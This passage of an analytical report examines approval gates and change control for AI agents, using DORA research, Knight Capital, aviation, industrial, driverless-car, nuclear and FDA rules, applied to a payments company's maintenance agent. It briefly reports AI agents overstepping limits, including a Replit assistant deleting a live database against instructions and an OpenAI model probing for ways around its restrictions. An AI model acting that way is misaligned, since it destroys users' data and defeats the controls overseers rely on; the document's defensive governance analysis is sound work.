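In many companies, that body is a change advisory board, a committee from several departments that meets regularly to review proposed changes. The arrangement suited ITIL's process, which, according to O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps*, was built around big, infrequent changes. DevOps, a newer movement that brings together the people who write software and those who run it, favours small, frequent ones.

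Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim tested the boards' value in their book *Accelerate* (2018), using about 23,000 survey responses from 2014 to 2017. Respondents reported how long a change took to reach production, how often their team deployed, how quickly it restored service after a failure and what share of its changes failed. They also said whether their team needed outside approval for all changes, needed it only for high-risk changes, relied on colleagues to review each other's work, or had no approval process.

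Approval by an outside body was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent deployment and slower recovery. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes research which found that such approval "had no correlation with change fail rate". Teams that relied on peer review, or had no approval process, delivered software better than teams that needed outside approval. Octopus Deploy sells software for automating releases, but the finding comes from the researchers it quotes.

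These surveys grew into a research programme called DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA, unrelated to the EU financial resilience law with the same initials). Its 2019 report again found that outside approval slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it reduced failures. The data also supported the explanation that when approval takes weeks, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are harder to check and do more damage when they fail. DORA recommends peer review, with automated tests to catch mistakes early.

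Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Performance includes speed, however, so an organisation with a slow approval board could score badly even if the board caused no failures.

Surveys like these can show that boards and poor delivery occur together, but they can't establish whether one causes the other. A company may create a board because it had a serious outage. Banks are also more likely than start-ups to have both boards and old systems that are hard to change. And respondents estimate their own failure rates, which some may not know well.

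The lack of a link between board approval and failure rates also doesn't rule out a large benefit. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 changes a year and 160 of them fail. If a board prevents one disaster, the failure rate falls from 1.60% to 1.59%. No survey would detect that difference, even if the disaster would have bankrupted the firm.

Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed records of more than a million changes that financial firms made to live systems in 2019. About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes, although major changes generally received more scrutiny. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected no changes all year.

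Major changes are more complicated, so their higher failure rate doesn't prove that the boards were useless. Teams may also prepare more carefully when they know a board will question them. Still, a board that has never rejected a change gives little assurance that it would reject a bad one, and the FCA questioned how effective the boards were.

Like DORA, the FCA found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. But it also found that firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year had fewer incidents than firms with newer ones, which suggests that formal control is not simply a burden. *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, reports a survey in which effective change management correlated strongly with systems staying available, but sending every change to a board did not. The link between effective change management and availability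 may be partly circular, since people whose systems rarely fail are likely to call their change management effective.

More recent work adds a reason to keep some kind of review. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), DORA's 2025 study of nearly 5,000 technology professionals associated greater use of AI with faster delivery but less stable systems. This is another correlation, and it doesn't compare boards with peer review, but it suggests that faster releases with AI aren't necessarily safer.

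The research on approval boards is evidence against only some mandatory gates. The outsiders in these studies were mostly managers and committees in the same company, asked to approve individual changes to systems they didn't work on. The findings are a good reason not to make a regulator approve each promotion of a maintenance agent, but they don't count against a law that requires a second engineer to review it, since peer review is what DORA recommends instead.

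### Legal controls on automated trading

The rules for trading software are the closest legal precedent for gates on AI agents. Trading software has acted without a person's approval for much longer than AI agents have, and a fault in it can spread losses across a market in minutes.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. These controls must block erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed credit or capital limits the broker has set.

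The European Union's Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm and specifies more of the procedure.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | No separate testing step | Tests away from live trading before a new algorithm or a substantial update |
| Approval | None for each release | Someone whom senior management has designated authorises the deployment |
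| Limits | The broker sets credit and capital limits | The firm sets limits on orders, positions, instruments and trading venues before deployment |
| Stopping | Controls must block orders that breach the limits | The firm must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately |
| Yearly check | A review of the controls, and certification by the chief executive | A self-assessment, which senior management approves |

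Both rules make the firm responsible for setting and checking most of its own criteria, and the regulator can punish it for inadequate controls. The European rule sets a few numerical limits itself, such as requiring monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

The limits work outside the trading algorithm, so they should block an excessive order whatever the algorithm calculates. The payments company could enforce the maintenance agent's one-server limit the same way.

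### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. One of its main systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how an update to this system went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

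The system still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg without it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would start the new code instead.

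A technician at Knight failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work, and nobody checked it. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't review them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when to stop. The system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders.

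Knight's engineers tried to fix the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, and the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

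The market access rule was already in force more than a year before the failure. Its first compliance date was 14 July 2011, and the remaining requirements took effect in November 2011. This was the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

Knight had checked itself and concluded that it complied. Its staff mostly listed the controls they already had and confirmed that those worked, without asking what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the yearly certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. The SEC found that this was a drafting mistake he hadn't noticed.

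An inspector could have found a more serious problem by testing one of the limits. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders. Staff had to monitor the account on a screen that didn't display the limit and gave no automatic alert.

Knight's loss also complicates the argument that companies will be careful because failures cost them money. Knight lost about 38 times as much from the failure as it paid in fines, so it had a strong financial reason to prevent the failure. It also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a live system, but it fixed that problem without reviewing its controls more broadly. A company that correctly judges what a failure would cost can still take too much risk if it badly underestimates the chance of one.

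A change advisory board probably wouldn't have helped Knight much, because the plan to replace the old code was reasonable and the mistake was made while carrying it out. The SEC thought that "a simple double-check of the deployment" could have revealed the missed server. Rule 15c3-5 doesn't mention such a check, and Knight could have believed that its controls were "reasonably designed" without one. A law that named the check would have been easier to follow, and compliance would have been easier to inspect.

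The staged release gave Knight little protection either. Knight copied the code to a few servers at a time, but the exchange's programme didn't begin until 1 August, so no stage tested the new function on the orders it was meant for. The payments company could make the same mistake by giving its maintenance agent new permissions on one server during a week when nothing breaks.

Knight's attempted rollback is an even more relevant warning, because the maintenance agent restores earlier settings at tier 3. An old setting may have been safe only in combination with other settings that have since changed. Engineers should therefore run the agent's rollback drill on the current system and repeat it after any major change.

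### Changes that don't touch the code

Companies can apply most of this procedure to agents. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* describes a release process in which the company stores the agent's prompts, settings and test cases with its code. Automated tests then measure how often the agent completes its tasks, chooses the right tool and invents facts. A result outside the permitted range blocks the release. The company releases the new version to a small share of traffic first, returns to the previous version automatically if quality falls, and practises that return in advance.

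AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells the services it recommends for each step, but the steps would work with other suppliers' tools. Its advice on pass thresholds is less convincing. It suggests basing them on the agent's current performance at first, then tightening them as the agent's record improves. This can catch a release that makes the agent worse, but if the agent already loses one payment in a thousand, a new release that loses just as many will pass.

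Agents also change in ways that a normal code review would miss.

| What changes | Who might change it | Would a code review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The deployer's staff | Only if the company stores prompts with its code |
| A tool | The deployer or an outside supplier | Not if the supplier updates it remotely |
| The model | The developer | No |
| Permissions | A system administrator | Often not, because they sit in a separate system |
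| A document the agent consults | Anyone who can edit it | No |
| The agent's own notes | The agent | No |

A reviewer can often work out what a small code change will do by reading it, but the only way to learn the effect of even a small prompt change is to run the agent again, perhaps hundreds of times. The company therefore has to rely more on staged release and on limits outside the agent than it would for ordinary software.

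Changes to the model are the hardest to control, because the payments company doesn't make them. The FCA found that most firms in its review didn't effectively track changes by their suppliers. Firms said suppliers often didn't announce changes, yet such changes caused 22% of the third-party incidents reported to the FCA in 2019. The payments company could ask for a contract that gives it advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version of the model while it tests the next one. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get either.

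Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, offer a way to stop an old approval from covering a new version. At MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design tool, five automated processes plan, write, review and test code, while people control releases to customers. Each approval applies to one exact version of the code. It is valid only if

v(approved) = v(current)

and if an authorised person gave it, it covers the proposed action, and nobody has used it before. When someone added new code after one approval, the system discarded the approval and refused to reuse the earlier test results. Of five changes that reached the approval stage for a test release, three went ahead and two stopped.

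MewDesign's system also checks which version is running. Its engineers had found that a server could accept a request to install new code while still running the old version. Knight would have caught its mistake by running the same check on all eight of its servers. Five changes at one company are too few to show that the method prevents failures, and Pang and colleagues don't claim that it does.

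The version in their formula identifies the contents of a code repository. If the developer updated the model remotely, the identifier would stay the same and the old approval would still look valid. For an agent, the version would need more parts:

v = (code, prompt, model, tools, permissions)

A change to any item listed in the approval would cancel it. The company couldn't sensibly list the agent's own notes, because they may change on every run and no approval would last a day. It could instead clear the notes regularly or make sure they can't extend what the agent is able to do.

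There is still little evidence about agents that change live systems. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that run networks and computer services, including agents much like the maintenance agent. It finds fairly strong evidence for agents that read information and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change settings or act in a continuous loop. It proposes that each increase in autonomy come with its own permitted tools, checks the agent can't bypass, and duties for staged release and rollback. That is a sensible use of change control, but much of the support for it comes from older systems that didn't use language models.

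### Sign-off for changes made by AI

Amazon has had to decide whether work involving AI needs extra approval, but accounts of its decision conflict. In December 2025, an AWS service that customers use to track their spending was interrupted. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. AWS blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and denied that AI was the cause, according to The Stack, but it also introduced "mandatory peer review for production access".

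The two explanations can both be true. An agent that acts with an engineer's credentials can do whatever the engineer can, so excessive permissions become more dangerous when an agent gets them.

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early 2026. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false", and said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document initially named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it.

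According to Amazon, the one incident involving AI happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied, because there was none to review. A check on the action itself might have caught the mistake, whether a person or an AI had suggested it.

Amazon also reportedly moved closer to selecting changes by the damage they could do. NDTV, citing *Business Insider*, reports that a senior executive announced a 90-day programme of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. This approach also avoids having to decide which changes count as AI-assisted, which can be hard now that engineers use AI for so much of their work.

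There would also be too few senior engineers to approve everything. Bhati cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which autonomous coding agents increased saved code changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. At the payments company, a maintenance agent that proposed 20 repairs a day would take up five hours of an engineer's day if each review took 15 minutes.

In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes focusing human review on the most important changes. If an agent writes code for a function that regulators consider especially important, such as approving transfers, a person must approve both the plan and the release. For code that directly affects customers in other ways, a person approves only the release. Low-risk internal code can go live automatically, with monitoring. The agent that wrote the code can never approve its own release.

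Kang intends uncertain cases to receive the strictest review, but the published algorithm doesn't always ensure this. It checks whether a change directly affects customers before it checks whether the classification is uncertain. A customer-facing change of unclear regulatory importance would therefore get the middle level of review. The mistake is easy to correct, but a company that implemented the rules as published would reproduce it.

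The proposal also lets a type of change move to lighter review after 20 clean releases in a row, if compliance staff agree and other conditions hold. Twenty clean releases are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, so the compliance staff's judgement would matter more than the count. Kang estimates that the scheme would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of AI coding, but the estimate comes from a model, not from a company's use of the scheme.

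Some companies use AI for part of the review. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses AI to enforce its engineering standards throughout software development. AI review could relieve the shortage of reviewers, but Bhati asks what independent evidence remains when one model writes a change and another approves it. If the payments company used the same model to write and review its changes, the review might rest on the mistaken assumption that produced the bad repair. A fixed check that compares payment records before and after the repair would not depend on a model's judgement.

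## What safety-critical industries require and who writes their criteria

The market access rule left Knight Capital to decide which controls were "reasonably designed". Companies have less freedom in industries where a software fault can kill people, although the laws there contain little about software. The law usually either requires a company to get approval before it operates or makes it responsible for the risk. An industry committee often writes the detailed criteria, and a regulator decides how far to accept them.

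| Activity | What the law requires | Who writes the detailed criteria | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying a new type of airliner | Approval of the design | Aviation industry committees | The manufacturer |
| Running a chemical plant in Britain | Risks as low as is reasonably practicable | Engineers on an international standards committee | An assessor independent of the design team |
| Running driverless cars in California | A state permit for each stage | The state sets the conditions, and the company chooses most of its tests | The company |
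| Changing a US nuclear plant | Permission for any change that fails a legal test | The regulator wrote the test, and a trade association wrote guidance on applying it | The plant's operator |
| Updating AI in a US medical device | Authorisation, which can cover future changes | The manufacturer proposes them and the regulator agrees | The manufacturer |

In all five, the company or an assessor it chooses does most of the checking, and a public authority can stop the activity.

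### Aircraft software

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can carry passengers in it in the United States. The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. For a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft, the guideline is about one per billion flight hours. The regulations contain little about software, so manufacturers rely on DO-178C, a standard written by a joint committee of the industry bodies RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe.

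The manufacturer first works out what would happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. That effect determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the manufacturer must meet. One objective is that the finished program handles abnormal inputs. Some objectives require independent verification.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independent verification |
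|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 or 33 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to some people on board, or a large loss of safety | 69 | 18 or 21 |
| C | A much smaller safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 or 8 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 or 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Published counts for the last column differ, and the higher ones come from Rapita Systems, a supplier of software testing tools. On either count, Level A has only two more objectives than Level B but requires independent verification of 12 more, so its extra assurance comes largely from having someone else check the work.

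"Independent" means that the manufacturer can document that the person who verified an item did not write it. The verifier can be a colleague, even for software that could bring down an airliner. The FAA provides the outside check. It receives the manufacturer's plan and summary of the results, and can ask for any other record.

The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes DO-178C as an acceptable way to show compliance with the regulations, "but not the only means". Although the circular is not a regulation, a manufacturer that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects.

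Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, allows alternatives to the standard on similar terms. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) requires that another method provide an equivalent level of software safety and that EASA approve it. The burden of having to prove equivalence makes the voluntary standard close to compulsory.

A payments regulator could copy this arrangement. It could require a company to show that its maintenance agent was safe enough for tier 3, accept an industry standard as one way to show it, and let the company propose another. The regulator would need staff who could tell whether a rollback test was adequate, but they would not have to write the test themselves.

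### Industrial safety systems

Chemical plants, factories and railways use IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or related standards for their own sectors. These cover the systems that step in when something goes wrong, such as one that opens a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers call each such task a safety function and give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much it must reduce the risk. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, gives the failure ranges:

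| SIL | Chance of failing when needed, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

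If d is the number of times a year that the safety function has to act and q is its chance of failing when it does, the expected number of dangerous events each year is

d × q

Suppose the pressure in the tank gets too high about once a year and the valve system fails one time in 200, which is within the SIL 2 range. The pressure would then get too high with no working protection about once every 200 years.

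These ranges are most useful for parts that wear out at a known rate. Lundteigen notes that the calculated probabilities leave out some kinds of failure and are of little help in writing software. A SIL therefore also determines how strictly engineers must work. At SIL 3 and 4, for example, the standard highly recommends systematic checks for programming constructs that often cause errors. IEC (2022) explains that the levels exist largely because of failures such as wrong specifications and software errors. Like aviation, these industries control software mainly through how people design and check it.

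According to the IEC's overview, safety regulators use international standards as a basis for "accepted good practice". A plant operator who ignores IEC 61508 may therefore have to justify that decision to an inspector, even where no law mentions the standard. But a certificate doesn't guarantee approval. The 61508 Association (2023), in guidance on a private scheme for assessing software, warns that British safety inspectors have not committed to accepting such an assessment as sufficient evidence.

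The maintenance agent is more like a plant's ordinary control system than its emergency valve. Its safety functions would be the one-server limit, the stop control and the check that compares payment records. Under IEC 61508, the SIL applies to a safety function, so the strictest engineering would go into these three functions.

Lundteigen writes that the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI. Engineers can't state in advance everything a trained model should do, review its code in the usual way or count on it to behave as expected. On that reading, the payments company couldn't use a language model as the guard either. A monitor like the one OpenAI built to examine whole sessions could add protection, but the company would still need a fixed limit behind it. A 2024 report from ISO and the IEC explores ways to use AI in safety functions, and committees are now turning it into a standard.

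### How independent the assessor must be

IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, contains a deployment gate. Before a safety system goes into operation, an independent assessor must check whether the company has met the requirements that apply by then. According to Lundteigen, one or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on interviews and spot checks. Further assessments follow at regular intervals, for example every five years. The gate therefore costs little compared with the plant, but an assessor who reads only a sample of the documents can miss a fault in the rest.

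Under IEC 61508, the assessor's required independence depends on the highest safety integrity level (SIL) in the system, according to Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*. The standard recognises three degrees of independence: an independent person, department or organisation. For the middle SILs it gives two options, and the more independent one suits designs that are new, complex or unlike anything the company has built before.

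If each of the maintenance agent's tiers corresponds to one SIL, the rule works out as follows:

| Tier | Minimum assessor | Assessor if the technology is new or complex |
|---|---|---|
| 1, reads logs | A person who did not work on the agent | The same |
| 2, drafts changes | A person who did not work on the agent | A separate department |
| 3, applies reversible changes | A separate department | A separate organisation |
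| 4, works unsupervised | A separate organisation | The same |

Agents are new and complex, so the right-hand column is the better guide. It would require a separate organisation to assess the move to tier 3, which is stricter than a voluntary gate that requires only an assessor from outside the team that built the agent. The comparison is rough because IEC 61508 bases its levels on potential harm, while the tiers are based on the agent's permissions. If the agent at tier 3 could reach only one small merchant's server, the company could justify a less independent assessor.

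A "separate organisation" can be part of the same company. Omron, which makes industrial controls, quotes a note in the standard that lets a company use its own specialists if their management and resources are separate from those of the development team. A large payments company might meet this condition with a safety group that does not report to the head of operations, but a firm with six engineers might have to hire an outsider even for tier 1. Intertek (2026) already offers to serve as the independent organisation for SIL 3 and above.

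### California's permits for driverless cars

California's rules for self-driving cars are the closest legal example of promotion by tier. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three permits, and each successive permit requires less human supervision.

| Permit | Who supervises | Some of what the company must provide | Nearest tier for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver in the car, ready to take over | Earlier tests under controlled conditions, and $5 million of insurance or other cover | Tier 3, with an engineer watching |
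| Testing without a driver | A remote operator | A communication link, and a plan for dealing with the police and emergency services | Tier 3, with an engineer on call |
| Public deployment | The company, as part of its service | Test results, a data recorder, and a statement that it is satisfied the cars are safe | Tier 4 |

Each permit applies only under stated conditions, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. These conditions resemble the boundary in Hsu and colleagues' Agent Reliability Profile, except that driving outside them breaks the law. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, needs the department's approval before it takes them to new parts of the state. A separate state commission decides whether a company may charge passengers.

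The department has never set a maximum crash rate for deployment. The company decides how to test its cars and certifies that it is satisfied with the results. In 2025 the department proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars before a company could advance to the next stage. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road, so 50,000 miles would reveal almost nothing about fatal crashes. The minimum could still stop a company from advancing with a car that can't manage ordinary traffic.

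Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed all three stages by 2021. In August 2023 the state commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, but here it injured her further. A rollback can also cause further harm if the agent misjudges the fault it is meant to undo.

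On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public deployment, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so in effect it went down two tiers. According to the department, Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

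The permits let the department restrict Cruise easily, because it didn't have to prove a crime or wait for a lawsuit. But the department took 22 days to act, and it had relied on the company for evidence. A regulator that issued permits for agents would need direct access to server records.

The state has also made it easier to learn about smaller failures. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, they couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

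California can examine each company's move to the next permit stage because only a few dozen companies hold permits. Prior approval of AI agents is practical only for a similarly small group, such as agents that could stop payments for a whole country.

### Changes after approval

An approval covers a system as it was when assessed, but engineers start changing it soon afterwards. The IEC's overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. Changes made after the system entered service were the primary cause of 20% of them, compared with 15% for design and implementation and 44% for faulty specifications. The sample is small, but it suggests that a gate before launch isn't enough on its own.

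In aviation, the manufacturer analyses each change to approved software to find out what it affects and which checks to repeat. Under the FAA's circular, engineers should also be able to confirm which version is loaded on the aircraft. The analysis works well when the manufacturer can trace a change through the code, which the payments company can't do when a developer replaces a model.

Two other American rules are more useful for agents. Suppose a payments regulator has approved the maintenance agent for tier 3 and must approve any important change to it. The developer then releases a new version of the agent's model that diagnoses faults faster and, unlike the old version, can write and run short scripts.

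**The nuclear test.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets the operator of a nuclear plant make some changes without asking permission. The operator compares each change with the safety analysis that supported the plant's licence. If the change would alter the technical specifications attached to the licence, or meets any of eight criteria, the operator must apply to the commission first. The eight form four pairs, which the payments company could adapt like this:

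| Question | Answer for the new model |
|---|---|
| Would a known failure become more than minimally more likely? | Nobody knows until the company tests the model |
| Would a known failure do more than minimally more damage? | No, if the one-server limit still holds |
| Could a new kind of failure occur? | Yes, if the agent can run its own scripts |
| Would the change weaken a basic safety limit or depart from the approved way of assessing safety? | No |

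The third answer means the company must ask for permission. If its software blocked the scripts, the answer would probably be no, and the update would depend on the test results. The company can therefore avoid many applications for permission by keeping the limits outside the model. If it relied on the model's own judgement to avoid harm, it could rarely rule out a new kind of failure.

Nuclear operators must keep a written evaluation of each change made under the rule and send the commission a summary at least every two years. Here too, a private body explains how to meet a legal test. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the operators' trade association, writes guidance that the commission has endorsed and operators mostly follow.

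The rule's weakness is that operators judge their own changes, and a company that wants a change quickly may persuade itself that the change is minor. In 2010 and 2011 the operator of the San Onofre plant in California installed new steam generators, largely on the basis of its own evaluation under the rule. In January 2012 a tube leaked, inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the plant never restarted.

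**The plan agreed in advance.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in 2022. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan", which for AI has three parts. The payments company's plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the payments company might write |
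|---|---|
| The planned changes | Newer versions of the same developer's model, with the same tools and permissions |
| How it will test and release them | Replay 500 past faults without losing a payment, then run the new version on one live server for a week |
| Why the risks stay acceptable | The one-server limit and the stop control don't depend on the model |

If the new model passed these tests with its scripts blocked, the company could install it without seeking approval again. Allowing the scripts would require a new approval, because the plan covers only the existing tools and permissions. If the model failed, the agent would stay on the old version.

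Both rules lead to the same result for the scripts, but they require the work at different times. The nuclear rule requires a new judgement about every change, whereas the FDA's approach puts most of the argument into the original plan, before anyone is in a hurry to release an update. The FDA's approach also suits agents better than a certificate such as Hsu and colleagues' Profile, which would lapse with every new model. However, a medical device company usually controls its own software, but the payments company rents its model. If the developer withdraws the old version, the payments company cannot go back to it, so the plan should state who takes over in that case.

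Similar thinking has reached robotics. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft paper from the company Wybe Labs, suggest a pre-approved range of changes for systems that keep learning or whose reference material keeps changing. They define compliance as a distance:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

Here S(t) is the state of the system at time t, and B is the range of conditions that the original approval covered. The distance is zero while the system stays inside that range. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can calculate the distance as a single number, so a company would have to watch several indirect measures.

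Their more practical suggestion is to treat changes in the robot's surroundings separately from changes in its behavior. If the robot starts behaving differently, its owner should reduce its authority. If only its workplace has changed, the old approval no longer fits the job, and the owner should have the robot certified again. The maintenance agent could therefore need a new approval without being updated, for example after the company bought a rival and connected its servers.

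### What carries over to agents

Safety-critical industries depend on conditions that mostly don't hold for AI agents. Their engineers can specify what the software should do, change it slowly, know how it usually fails, and have records of past accidents.

**Specified behaviour.** *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, sets out the argument implied by DO-178C step by step and finds that it depends on correct requirements for the wider system and on a separate safety process. If those are wrong, the software can meet every objective and still be dangerous, as it was on the Boeing 737 MAX. The maintenance agent starts with even less, because "repair faults" is not a list of requirements that anyone could trace through a model, and the company can fully specify only what the agent may touch.

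The committee that wrote DO-178C first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011, and regulators recognised the result in 2013. If a committee worked at that pace on agents, several generations of models would be released and replaced before it finished. One alternative is an assurance case, a written argument that links each claim about a system's safety to evidence. A report from SRI, a research institute, suggests such cases could in principle adapt to new techniques faster than guidelines. Holloway and Graydon also think this approach looks feasible for aircraft software. But an assessor has to judge each argument individually, so two assessors may disagree more often than if they used the same checklist.

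Engineers know from experience that valves stick and sensors drift, but AI agents still fail in ways their owners thought they had excluded. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

The SIL calculation also assumes that dangerous situations arise by chance. If a programming mistake lets one in 200 possible commands get past the one-server limit, a random fault would rarely produce one of them. But an agent that kept looking for a way around the limit, as OpenAI's long-running model did with its restrictions, could find one in an afternoon.

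Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft crash on record has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. This is evidence in the standard's favour, but it doesn't cover software that correctly follows a dangerous specification, as happened with the 737 MAX. Holloway and Graydon add that neither DO-178C nor its companion document usually explains why meeting a set of objectives is enough, so confidence in the standard must come partly from its safety record. A standard for agents that copied all 71 objectives would start without such a record.

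Grading by consequence still works without these conditions, because people can judge how bad a failure would be before they know how likely it is. But the scale has to suit the industry. On aviation's scale, the maintenance agent would fall into Level E, which has no objectives, because it can't hurt anyone on an aircraft. A payments regulator would have to decide what counts as catastrophic in its own field, such as a day without card payments across the country.

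The rule on independence also carries over, because it concerns who the assessor works for, whatever the technology. IEC 61508 makes it stricter when a design is new. Eide and Holt add the rule that if assessors don't agree closely enough on a quality, the owner should stop certifying it and have a person supervise it instead. The judges in Naik and colleagues' study rarely agreed on whether an agent reports its own failures. Under this rule, the payments company would have an engineer check the servers' records, whatever the agent reported.

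Agreeing on changes in advance also works, provided the plan describes permissions and tests, but a plan that tried to describe how the next model will think would be worthless.

Numerical failure targets don't carry over, at least not to an AI agent as a whole. Levy and Perl cite aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours as proof that regulators can set verifiable numbers for very complex systems, but that limit applies to a function of the aircraft, such as flight control, which usually has backups. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, doesn't assign a failure rate to the software. Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing alone, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure, more than 340,000 years.

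The best defense of statistical tests is that aviation can manage without a measured failure rate because engineers can trace each requirement to the code. Nobody can do this for a neural network, so statistical tests may be the best evidence available. This is a fair point about common failures, but not about the rare disasters for which aviation set such a strict limit.

Aviation's methods are better suited to the guards around an agent. The one-server limit can be short, ordinary code with a precise specification. A second engineer can read all of it, test it with abnormal inputs and confirm that the approved version is running on every server. If the limit holds, the agent can damage at most one server at a time through its permitted tools.

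Some agents have no such limit. If the payments company used an agent to decide which transactions looked fraudulent, every wrong decision would be an action the agent was allowed to take. The company could cap how many payments the agent blocked in an hour, but no fixed rule could determine whether it had blocked the right ones. For that agent, the company would have to rely much more on human reviewers and customer complaints.

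## Who can be trusted to set the threshold and check the evidence

A low cap on how many payments a fraud-detection agent may block in an hour lets more fraud through, while a high cap lets the agent block more payments from honest customers before anyone steps in. Engineers can estimate how many people each cap would hurt, but those estimates don't determine which group should bear the loss. The maintenance agent raises the same problem at tier 3, where faster repairs help the payments company but expose merchants to some extra risk.

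### Five candidates and four tests

Whoever sets a threshold should know enough to choose a sensible one, gain nothing from a lenient one and be able to revise it before it goes out of date. They also need some right to decide what risk other people bear. Five kinds of organisation could do the job:

| | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Right to decide for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
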